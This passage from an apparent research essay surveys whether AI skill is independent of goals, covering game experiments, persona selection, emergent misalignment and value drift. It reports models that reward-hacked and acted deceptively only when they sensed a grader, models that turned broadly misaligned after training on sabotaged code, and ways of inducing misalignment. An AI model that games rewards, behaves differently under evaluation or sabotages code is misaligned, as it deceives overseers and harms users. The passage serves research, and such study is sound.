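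Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further without changing any weights. Their software has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. The scores are somewhat generous because the researchers reran games that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

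The models improved as well. With the standard software, GPT-6 Astra scored eight times as high on the hidden games as GPT-5.6 Sol had in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) stresses that different software raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. But that software only preserved the model's own earlier work and gave it no information about the games, so the skill must have come from the model.

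By November, GPT-6.2 had reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%, according to ARC Prize's published results. Smaller models scored far lower, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.8% and Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8%. Good software can make up for some of a smaller model's disadvantage. The research group Tufa Labs won a contest for open systems with 72.56% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). At the contest's midpoint, its entry was a small open language model that played by writing and running Python (ARC Prize, 2026).

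It isn't clear which stage of training closed the gap. The technical report notes that base models without a reasoning process still did poorly in March on ARC-AGI-1, a much simpler puzzle test from 2019, so post-training probably contributed a lot. Practice on similar puzzle games may also have helped, although the hidden games make simple memorisation unlikely. The report suggests that developers' models had seen a great deal of material like the earlier ARC puzzles, since Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' colour code without being told it.

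### Which failures limit the general claim?

Models do poorly on rare concepts because they saw few examples of them in training, which supports the premise that competence comes from pretraining. The gene experiments also show a gap in the training data, but there the data lacks a whole kind of evidence, the results of interventions. Observing a system doesn't always reveal what would happen if someone intervened in it, and an agent with any goal has to predict the effects of its own actions. Language models have an advantage here because they learn from text that describes many experiments, and RL lets them try actions and see the results.

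The orbit and Othello studies are a more serious problem for the argument from transfer. The training data contained plenty of relevant examples, but the networks learned mainly what they needed to predict the next token. The orbit model, for example, was excellent at predicting where a planet would be but poor at predicting the force on it. Pretraining therefore made the networks much better suited to some goals than to others in the same domain, before anyone had chosen a goal.

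We don't know how far this applies to large language models. Predicting a physics textbook requires some grasp of Newton's law, because the textbook states the law and uses it to solve problems. Broad data make many more distinctions useful for prediction, so fewer shortcuts work everywhere. But where people have written little, a model may predict the available text well without learning what an unusual task would require.

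The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100% in about six months, which suggests that a current failure may not be permanent. The results also strengthen the case that developers can direct one model to very varied objectives, including ones it has to discover. But people could work out the goals of these games within about 20 minutes, because the designers tested the games on people and kept only those that people could solve.

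## Are pretrained models as good at pursuing unusual goals as ordinary human ones?

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how well a model would pursue a goal that people rarely have. A direct test would keep the model's knowledge and situation the same, change only the objective, and compare performance. Very few published experiments are close to this design. Those that are suggest that changing only the objective often reduces performance only slightly, but they mostly use small games and goals that many people share.

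### Playing to win and playing to lose

In Nim, two players take turns removing as many objects as they like from any one of several heaps. Whoever takes the last object wins in normal play but loses in misère play. *Word Subtraction Games* (2026) applies the same reversal to a related family of games and points out that the legal moves stay the same.

Suppose a game of Nim has heaps of three and five objects. The best move is to take two from the larger heap, leaving three and three, whether taking the last object wins (normal play) or loses (misère play). If the opponent then takes two, the heaps contain one and three. The player should now take two from the larger heap in normal play, leaving one and one, but all three in misère play, forcing the opponent to take the last object. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) notes that the standard theory of Nim still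 applies to most misère positions, except when every heap has only one object.

Someone who understands what each move leads to therefore has to change very little to pursue the new goal. But a program that had only learned to rate moves by how well they worked in normal play would struggle. Reversing its ratings wouldn't help, because it would then reject the one good opening move.

Some objectives are also easier than others, so their scores need a common scale. One option is

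share of attainable score = (score − random score) / (best possible score − random score)

Random play scores 0 on this scale and perfect play scores 1. If a model scored 0.9 when playing to win and 0.6 when playing to lose, the new goal would seem to have reduced its skill. The researcher would still have to rule out the possibility that losing is harder to plan, for instance by training separate programs from scratch on each version of the game.

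### Matrix games and negotiation

An early experiment in *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman, 2023) came close to this design. It tested a version of Codex on 35 games in which two players each choose between two actions with known payoffs. Suppose one action would give the model 5 points and its opponent 1, while the other would give the model 3 and its opponent 4. A selfish player should choose the first action, and a player trying to help the opponent should choose the second. The experiment also included an invented objective called "daxity", which is the player's own payoff minus the opponent's. The table shows how often the model chose the best action.

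| Model's objective | Opponent's objective | Instruction only | Told to think step by step | Shown how to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | 29% | 49% | 100% |
| Own payoff | Help the model | 51% | 63% | 100% |
| Help the opponent | Own payoff | 3% | 51% | 100% |
| Joint payoff | Joint payoff | 63% | 66% | 100% |
| Daxity | Daxity | 23% | 43% | 94% |

For the last column, the prompt contained two worked examples that went through the possible outcomes and valued them. In both, the players maximised their own payoffs, so the model had to adapt the method to the other objectives itself.

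With only an instruction to help its opponent, the model was right in one game out of 35. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the model was probably following some other rule consistently. Once the prompt showed it how to reason, it was right in all 35. With daxity it was right in two fewer games, a difference too small to mean much.

These results are mostly of historical interest. Codex was much weaker than current models, and the prompt listed every payoff, so the model needed no knowledge of the world. But they illustrate how a model can score low on a new objective because it lacks a general procedure, rather than because the objective is difficult.

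Negotiation takes more skill. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used a game in which two players talk about how to divide some books, hats and balls. The players value the items differently, each knows only their own values, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The researchers could change the objective with a single number, λ:

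reward = own points + λ × the other player's points

With λ = 0 the players' goals are selfish, with λ = 1 their goal is the highest total, and with λ = −1 each player's goal is to beat the other. The table shows the average scores when a model played against a copy of itself, with the share of the highest possible average in brackets.

| Model | Selfish | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.4 (5%) | 0.7 (5%) |
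| GPT-4 | 4.3 (57%) | 8.8 (59%) |
| GPT-3.5 after training on its own better games | 5.8 (77%) | 12.1 (81%) |

Each model did about equally well under both objectives, relative to what was possible. Liao and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model in the last row for each objective, so that result shows that the model could learn either one, not that a single trained copy could switch between them. The trained copies also did better with human partners.

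When each player wanted to beat the other, training did not improve the model's performance against GPT-4. But rivals in this game have almost no reason to agree, because any deal that puts one player ahead puts the other behind, and the player who is behind would do better with no deal. The lack of improvement therefore isn't good evidence that the goal was too strange for the model.

Other recent studies alter the winning conditions of board games, but they mostly test whether models understand the rules. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.997 on checkers and 0.999 on a version with new goals. The other three models also did no worse on the altered version. But the scores seem to measure how accurately a model works out the game's states or legal moves, not how well it plays.

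*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) asks models to judge unfamiliar board games, for example by estimating the first player's chance of winning. A related study of human judgements, *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), includes games in which whoever gets three in a row first loses. Having models play both these games and the usual versions, in which three in a row wins, against strong opponents would be a much more direct test of whether they pursue unusual goals as well as ordinary ones.

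Even then, researchers would have to separate the effect of an unusual goal from that of an unfamiliar game. In *TTT-Bench*, models that excelled at hard maths often failed at four simple new games similar to tic-tac-toe, even though the goal was just to win.

### Common and rare versions of a task

An unusual goal may also require answers or procedures that rarely occur in the pretraining data. Language models learn by predicting internet text, so *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that they would do better when the correct answer is a probable sequence of words, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant, such as forming an acronym.

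In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". o1 decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answers were the most probable kind of text and 47% when they were the least probable.

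McCoy and colleagues also compared common and rare versions of the same task. Sorting words into reverse alphabetical order, for example, takes the same comparisons as ordinary sorting but has the opposite aim. Earlier models had done much worse on some of the rare versions, but o1 did about equally well on both. It formed acronyms correctly 100% of the time from the first letters of words and 99.9% of the time from the second letters, though it used far more tokens for the second letters. But when they made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at the reverse.

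In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other models on counterfactual tasks, which change an assumption behind a familiar task. One example was adding in base 9, where 15 + 26 is 42 instead of 41. The models did clearly worse than on the ordinary versions, which suggested that some of their skill depended on the usual conditions.

Newer models handle unfamiliar presentation better. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins. The numbers fit into a three-by-three grid in which every line adds up to 30, so the game has the same structure as tic-tac-toe. Of six small and medium-sized models, three chose the best moves more often in the disguised game, two less often, and one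 equally often. GPT-5 mini rose from 92% to 97%, while GPT-5 nano fell from 88% to 79%.

Recognising the original game doesn't fully explain these scores. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries for this version, but it chose a best move 99% of the time. But the goal was still the ordinary one of getting three in a row, so models that recognised the game could use strategies they already knew. Many of those strategies would be wrong if getting three in a row meant losing.

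The models in both studies often wrote more when the task was less familiar. An unusual goal may therefore first increase the computing a reasoning model needs, and reduce its success only when the task is hard or computing is limited. Needing more computing would still be a disadvantage for an agent competing with others that have more ordinary goals.

### Can't, won't or didn't understand

A model that does worse with an unusual goal may lack the skill, but it may also be refusing, holding back or misunderstanding the goal. The difference matters for the argument from transfer because only a lack of skill would mean that agents with the unusual goal were less competent. A clearer instruction can correct a misunderstanding, and further training can often remove a refusal.

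Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, developed a way to separate a model's skill from its use of that skill. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of the model's skills − random score)

The formula compares the model's performance with the best that model is capable of, not with a perfect player's, so a weak model can score 1 if it performs as well as it can.

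In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the measurements were noisy. To measure its ability, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated which blocks an agent with errors of that size would choose. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated agent's towers average 18 cm, and the model's towers average 17 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 0.67.

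Most of the eight models tested fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks. Every model took more measurements when its whole task was to estimate a height than when the estimate was one step in building something. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped but didn't close the gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

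Everitt and colleagues tested only the goals stated in the prompt, and they note that models may also have learned to keep answers short, which conflicts with careful measurement. They didn't compare ordinary goals with strange ones. They could easily do so with their method, because building the shortest tower takes the same measurements as building the tallest. If a model could estimate heights well but did worse at building the shortest tower, its skill at measuring couldn't explain the difference.

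*Inverse IFEval* (2025) contains 1,012 questions with instructions that conflict with habits models commonly learn in post-training. Some ask for code without comments, and others ask for a deliberately wrong answer. On the wrong-answer questions in English, scores ranged from 0% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94% for o3-mini. Failures on these questions are unlikely to come from missing knowledge, because a model that can answer a question correctly usually knows enough to answer it wrongly on purpose.

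When instructed to give wrong answers, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering scored 58%, and the version that doesn't scored 22%. This suggests that the habit of answering correctly is strong but that a model can override it when it reasons about the instruction first. On questions that the model had to correct, however, the reasoning version did worse, scoring 6% compared with 35% for the other.

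Studies of fictional villains come closer to harmful goals. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 characters, from moral heroes to villains, in scenes taken mostly from existing stories. Another model graded each performance for inconsistencies with the character. The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Under the grading formula, the difference between heroes and villains equals about one extra minor inconsistency per performance.

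Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, since models did worst with traits such as deceit and manipulation. They told the models to act as expert actors, which should reduce outright refusals. Rarity in the training text probably isn't the main cause, because the models played egoists much worse than heroes even though egoists were more common in the full collection (27.5% of characters, compared with 23.6% for heroes and 2.6% for villains). This assumes that the models' pretraining data had similar proportions.

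The study didn't test base models, which would have shown more directly whether safety training was responsible. A model also doesn't need a real villain's skills to portray one convincingly, and a model that knows a lot of toxicology might still write a wooden speech for a poisoner. The results are better evidence of which characters models are inclined to portray than of how competently they could pursue those characters' goals.

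A good test of unusual goals would check for each explanation separately. Researchers could ask the model to rank several outcomes by how well they meet the objective, which would reveal a misunderstanding before play began. They could use harmless goals, such as losing at checkers, to avoid most refusals, and compare base models with their post-trained versions. They could also test the necessary skills under a neutral instruction. If a model understood the goal, had those skills and was trying, but still did worse than with an ordinary goal of equal difficulty, that would count against goal-independent competence.

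### Agents that receive their goal after training

A language model's choice of what to do can be partly separate from its knowledge of how to do it. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, studied a coding model with 32 billion weights as it worked through lists of small programming tasks. They found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) whose output indicated which task the model was about to do. When they copied this output from the model's run on a Python program into its run on an unfinished C++ program, the model wrote C++ code for the same task up to 96% of the time.

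One signal could therefore direct the model's knowledge of two programming languages. But the tasks were ordinary, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome, and a grading model counted partial solutions as successes. We don't know whether the model would form a clear signal for a very unusual aim, or whether that signal would work as well.

Some agents outside language make this separation explicit. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, let an agent explore an environment without any reward and gave it a goal only afterwards. During exploration, the agent learned two sets of features. The forward features, F, describe where an action leads in the long run, and the backward features, B, describe each state as a place the agent could reach. Together they estimate how often the agent will visit each state in future. To give the agent a reward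 r, someone calculates the instruction

z = E[r(s)B(s)]

The vector z is the average of the states' backward features, weighted by the reward in each state. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of F(s, a, z) · z, which estimates the total reward that will follow.

Suppose the agent is in the middle of three rooms. It gets +1 for each step that ends in the right-hand room and −1 for each that ends in the left-hand room, and each step counts 10% less than the one before. If it goes right and stays there, it collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it goes left first, then turns back and stays in the right-hand room, it collects −1 + 0 + 8.1 = 7.1. With perfect features, F · z gives these totals, so the agent goes right. Reversing the reward flips the sign of z, and the agent goes left just as competently without further training.

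Touati and Ollivier proved that a perfectly trained agent of this kind acts optimally for any bounded reward, so its competence within that environment does not depend on its goal. However, they guarantee that a perfect representation exists in a finite world only if it has more features than there are state-action pairs, which would be far too many even for a modest robot.

With fewer features, the agent can't represent some goals. Touati and Ollivier point out that the agent treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. If the features encode the agent's position but not the colour of the walls, and colour is unrelated to position, then a reward for being near red walls gives z = 0. The agent then has no reason to prefer one action to another, although it may be very good at reaching any specified place. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) states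 that a related method similarly produces an optimal policy if the reward is a weighted sum of the learned features. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) questions when forward-backward features exist and can be learned, and proposes a one-step alternative.

About 100 features were enough for navigation in Touati and Ollivier's experiments, but controlling a body is much harder. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) used the method to train Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body with 23 movable parts. A user can give it a reward, a pose to reach or a movement to copy, and it responds without further training. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that it is competitive with methods designed for particular tasks.

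Meta Motivo accepts any reward, but its training favours human movement. While it practises, it maximises

F(s, a, z) · z + α · Q(s, a, z)

Q is a learned estimate of how closely the movement that follows will resemble a large collection of recorded human motion, and α controls how much this resemblance counts. Suppose α is 1 and the reward is for moving quickly with the head near the ground. An awkward sideways roll might score 10 for the reward and −5 for resemblance, while crawling scores 8 and −1. The agent would learn to crawl, because crawling totals 7 and rolling totals 5, although rolling meets the stated goal better. Some of the agent's practice instructions also came directly from the recorded movements, so it got extra practice at goals those movements serve.

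The researchers used the recordings because an agent whose body falls over easily learns little from random movements, and without good data the method tends to produce only a few policies, which do poorly on the tasks people care about. The human data helped make the agent competent at many tasks, but probably also made it better at human-like goals than at others. To measure that difference, researchers could reward the agent for movements no person makes and compare it with specialists trained on those rewards alone.

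## Does training on human text shape which goals a model ends up with?

Language models learn from human-written text, which may bias their goals toward human ones, much as recordings of human movement probably biased Meta Motivo's. If so, the agents developers build will have a narrower range of goals than the orthogonality thesis allows.

### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) names an idea several earlier writers had proposed. To predict human writing, a model has to predict what the people in it will do. Suppose a story says Linda has asked David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. Continuing it well requires some representation of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and the AI systems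 of science fiction. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

On this account, the effect of a training example depends on what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. In its strictest form, training works like Bayes' rule:

P(character | prompt, answer) ∝ P(answer | character, prompt) × P(character)

Suppose the model starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is a careful programmer and 1% that it is a saboteur. A careful programmer leaves a security flaw in 1% of answers, and a saboteur leaves one in 50%. After one flawed answer, the probability of a saboteur rises to 34%, and after two it is 96%. But if the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would supply it about equally often, and the probability would stay near 1%. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat too strong, but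 they expect training to push in the direction it predicts.

Some of the evidence concerns how training generalises. When researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so. Another model, trained to use outdated names for birds, also stated that the United States has 38 states, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century.

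Finished assistants also show traces of human characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a "secret goal of", it continued with making paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI takeover. The researchers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, so this isn't evidence that the model had one. But it suggests that a model that has to invent a goal draws on its pretraining text, since post-training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

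The third kind of evidence comes from models' internal features. When researchers strengthen features that respond to sarcasm or secrecy in pretraining text, the Assistant becomes sarcastic or secretive. Other researchers found a direction in models' internal states that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful human professionals. Marks and colleagues warn that features reused from pretraining may simply be easier to interpret. If so, researchers would tend to overlook whatever post-training added.

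### Is there an agent behind the character?

If the Assistant accounts for everything an AI system does, developers only have to make sure that this character has good intentions. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything, and describe two opposing views. In one, the network is a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, wearing the Assistant as a mask. It has its own goals, plays the Assistant for its own reasons, and could stop doing so in an unusual situation. In the other, the network is like an operating system or a simulation engine. It has no goals, and any goal-directed behaviour belongs to the characters it simulates.

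Some positions fall in between. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the network to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system as a whole deceives the user by switching to Bob, even though neither character lies.

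Marks and colleagues argue that post-training will tend to reuse characters because the network already has them and developers reward behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person might show. They acknowledge that RL can also produce goal-directed behaviour without human examples, as in chess programs that learn from self-play.

Observations of Claude models don't settle the question. Outside the format of a conversation, the models mostly continue text as a base model would, with no sign of a hidden agenda. But in one test, a user's message described a coin flip that would decide the task, with heads meaning an easy probability question and tails a plan to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked to continue the user's text, gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. The preference held across 50 variants, while the base model gave each outcome about 50%. So the Assistant's preferences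 affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. This could mean that the network itself has acquired preferences, or that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters.

A later test supports the view that the Assistant has a central role. Some post-trained models can recognise their own writing, while base models can't. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) examines how this recognition changes when a model plays other characters, and concludes that the model mainly recognises the Assistant. But the Assistant may not be the only stable character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that a villainous persona also recurs unprompted in some fine-tuned models.

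An experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 is harder to explain. A comment on the essay *RL creates split personas* quotes the description in the company's August 2026 risk report. Researchers trained an early version of the model on a large and varied set of real reward hacks, which are ways of earning reward without doing the task as intended. The resulting model, "Hacker-Opus", took whatever actions it expected to score well in the current episode, including harmful and deceptive ones, but it appeared well behaved when nothing suggested a reward or a grader. If training had simply selected a dishonest character, the model should have been dishonest there too.

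The essay's explanation is that RL teaches a model to adopt, in each context, the persona most likely to earn reward there. Its author calls this far from proven, and one commenter doubts that the persona selection model would have made different predictions in advance. This is a real weakness, because if some persona can be found to fit any behaviour, the account explains results only after the fact. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) attempts a more specific account by relating how far a behaviour spreads to the difference between the persona the training context elicits and the model's default persona.

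### When a narrow skill changes broad behaviour

The best-known evidence for persona selection is a result called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On new coding requests, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to suggest that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman, and to assert that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before the training. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

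The rate depends heavily on the choice of questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the rate for GPT-4o was 6% on a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

The control experiments suggest that the apparent motive made the difference. The model did not become broadly misaligned when it was trained on secure code, or when the user in the training examples asked for the same insecure code, for example for teaching. A base model trained on the insecure code also became misaligned, so the effect doesn't depend on earlier training as an assistant.

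This result counts against the idea that skills and goals can be cleanly separated. The training examples contained only a technical skill, but a developer who used them would also have changed the model's apparent values. In human writing, people who quietly sabotage software tend to have other bad intentions, and a model that has learned this association can't easily take on one without the other. Betley and colleagues tracked the skill and the misalignment during training and concluded that stopping early wouldn't reliably prevent the misalignment while keeping the skill.

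Nadaf tested the role of personas more directly, in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. The differences between the model's internal states in the two cases gave a small set of directions, which overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects. Fine-tuning on harmful data normally made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. Removing these directions from its internal states throughout training reduced this to 0%, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

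Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so Nadaf didn't separate the two either. The experiment used one model that had already been post-trained, so it can't show that the directions came from pretraining. It also failed to reproduce one of the original contrasts. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and copies trained on the same code with an educational purpose did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

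Training on villainous text alone doesn't seem to be enough to make a model misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single features in aligned models. But fine-tuning on human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, whereas fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from the same content did. The persona account can accommodate this, since an answer given in the Assistant's place is much stronger evidence about the Assistant than a document about a manipulator.

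Training on harmless data can also make a model misaligned. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 27 billion weights on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. After training on mildly wrong mathematics, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most absurd mathematics. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had more strongly preferred the true answer to the one it was trained to give.

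They then changed single facts about recent events. For one version, they generated the training answers by telling a model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described to the model a world in which the fact was true. The first version caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and it tended to preserve more of the trained model's internal preference for the truth. This too fits the persona account, because a character who knowingly states falsehoods is a liar. But the usual measures of persona, applied to the training data beforehand, didn't predict which version would cause more misalignment, and a safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the data for either version.

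It is less clear how often this would happen in ordinary development. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument that training only on narrow data is unrealistic and that experiments should mix in ordinary material. It also cites a finding that models learn the broad change more easily than the narrow one, which would explain why the effect appears in so many settings. The spread may be predictable, though. According to *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), the rate at which a trained persona appears within its training subject often predicts the rate outside that subject.

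The separation between skills and values fails mainly during training. In the experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, teaching a model a skill also changed its apparent values, but even the most misaligned models kept nearly all of their general knowledge, at least as measured by a multiple-choice test.

### Adding better characters to the pretraining data

If a model draws the Assistant from its pretraining text, changing how that text portrays AI should change the Assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in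 high-stakes situations behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

Each test question described a situation, such as designing one's own successor, and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. The researchers wrote documents to match only some of the questions. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action when told it was an AI assistant.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
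|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so the 45% is only weak evidence that ordinary text makes a model lean toward bad behaviour. The fall to 9% is much more informative. Memorisation alone can't explain it, because the rate fell just as steeply on questions that no documents covered.

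All four versions then went through the same SFT and DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the one with good examples 9%. The gap between them had narrowed from 36 points to 25. Bad examples in pretraining don't necessarily make the finished model worse. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better than the ordinary one, possibly because it had learned to represent bad behaviour clearly enough for post-training to suppress it.

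Adding the documents only in a final billion tokens of training, half of them synthetic, gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, close to the 13.2% from including them throughout. The better-behaved models scored two to four points lower on average on tests of ability and were no more resistant to emergent misalignment than the others.

Safety examples made up less than a tenth of the post-training data, and most concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the deception and power-seeking in the test. The post-training also included no RL on checkable tasks. Post-training aimed at the behaviour in the test might have closed more of the gap.

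### How far post-training moves values

Other experiments show that post-training can move a model's expressed values quickly. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked models 550 questions about contested topics at many points during post-training and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They define a model's value on a topic as the average probability of each stance.

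Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, raised a small Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, another popular dataset, left that probability almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Later preference training usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values. Preference training on pairs built to differ in values could shift the model's answers, though.

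The range of possible results is wide. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained base models on survey questions to which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different answers. They score a model by

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers that match the first and second group's majority. By changing only the mixture of answers used for SFT, they produced versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The models also exaggerated the mixture, so one trained on 70% Democratic answers would agree with Democrats more than 70% of the time. Reasoning before answering reduced this exaggeration.

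Those scores come from reworded versions of the training questions. On new questions, the models shifted in the same direction but by less. A second round of SFT on a balanced mixture removed the preference regardless of the starting point, while DPO on a balanced mixture left it mostly in place. How well a model's value resists change therefore depends on the method used to change it.

Post-training can also erode a value by accident. *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) tested a Llama model that had been further trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. The model scored 60.2% on a test of moral reasoning about animals. Its score fell to 35.7% after SFT on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness, but rose to 65.2% after SFT on 5,000 coding examples. With RL instead of SFT, the scores on a larger, multilingual set of questions were 15.4% after helpfulness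 training and 30.3% after coding training.

Part of the drop may be a change in style, since a model that has learned to answer only what the user asked will bring up animals less often. Still, the contrast with coding suggests that related training displaces a value more than unrelated training does. This doesn't always hold, because in emergent misalignment, training on code changed the model's values.

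Post-training may also make models less human overall. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected the responses of 208,021 participants in psychological experiments and measured how much probability models gave to each response. Base models predicted people's responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The differences were small on average: 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models. In the Qwen family, though, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations.

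These experiments include tasks like pressing a key to show whether "bunkpunk" is a word, so the results provide little evidence about goals. Reasoning training rewards correct answers, and a model that avoids common human errors may still have, or appear to have, human goals. Training can also move a model closer to human behavior. Further training on people's choices made a model called Centaur better at predicting them, including in experiments it hadn't seen.

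### Expressed values and pursued goals

Nearly all of this evidence is about how models answer questions. A model whose answers favour one side is expressing a value, but it may not be pursuing a goal. To pursue a goal, it has to choose actions because of the outcome they lead to, and find another way if the first one fails. For example, a model could oppose deception in every survey and still deceive users when that helped it finish a task.

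Betley and colleagues describe emergent misalignment as "diffuse, non-goal-directed". A model that praises dictators in one answer and gives dangerous medical advice in the next is expressing bad values, but it isn't working toward a particular goal. Tice and colleagues likewise say their multiple-choice test measures propensities, not the ability to carry out a plan.

Hacker-Opus is closer to pursuing a goal, and its behavior depended heavily on the situation. According to the risk report, it didn't appear to be aware of its tendency to hack rewards, so asking it about its values would have been misleading. Something similar can happen outside experiments. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment as severe as it later found.

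Human text strongly affects which combinations of traits a model learns easily, and therefore how narrow training generalizes. It has much less influence on which values the model ends up expressing, because documents making up 1% of the training data, or a modest amount of supervised fine-tuning, can change those values a great deal.

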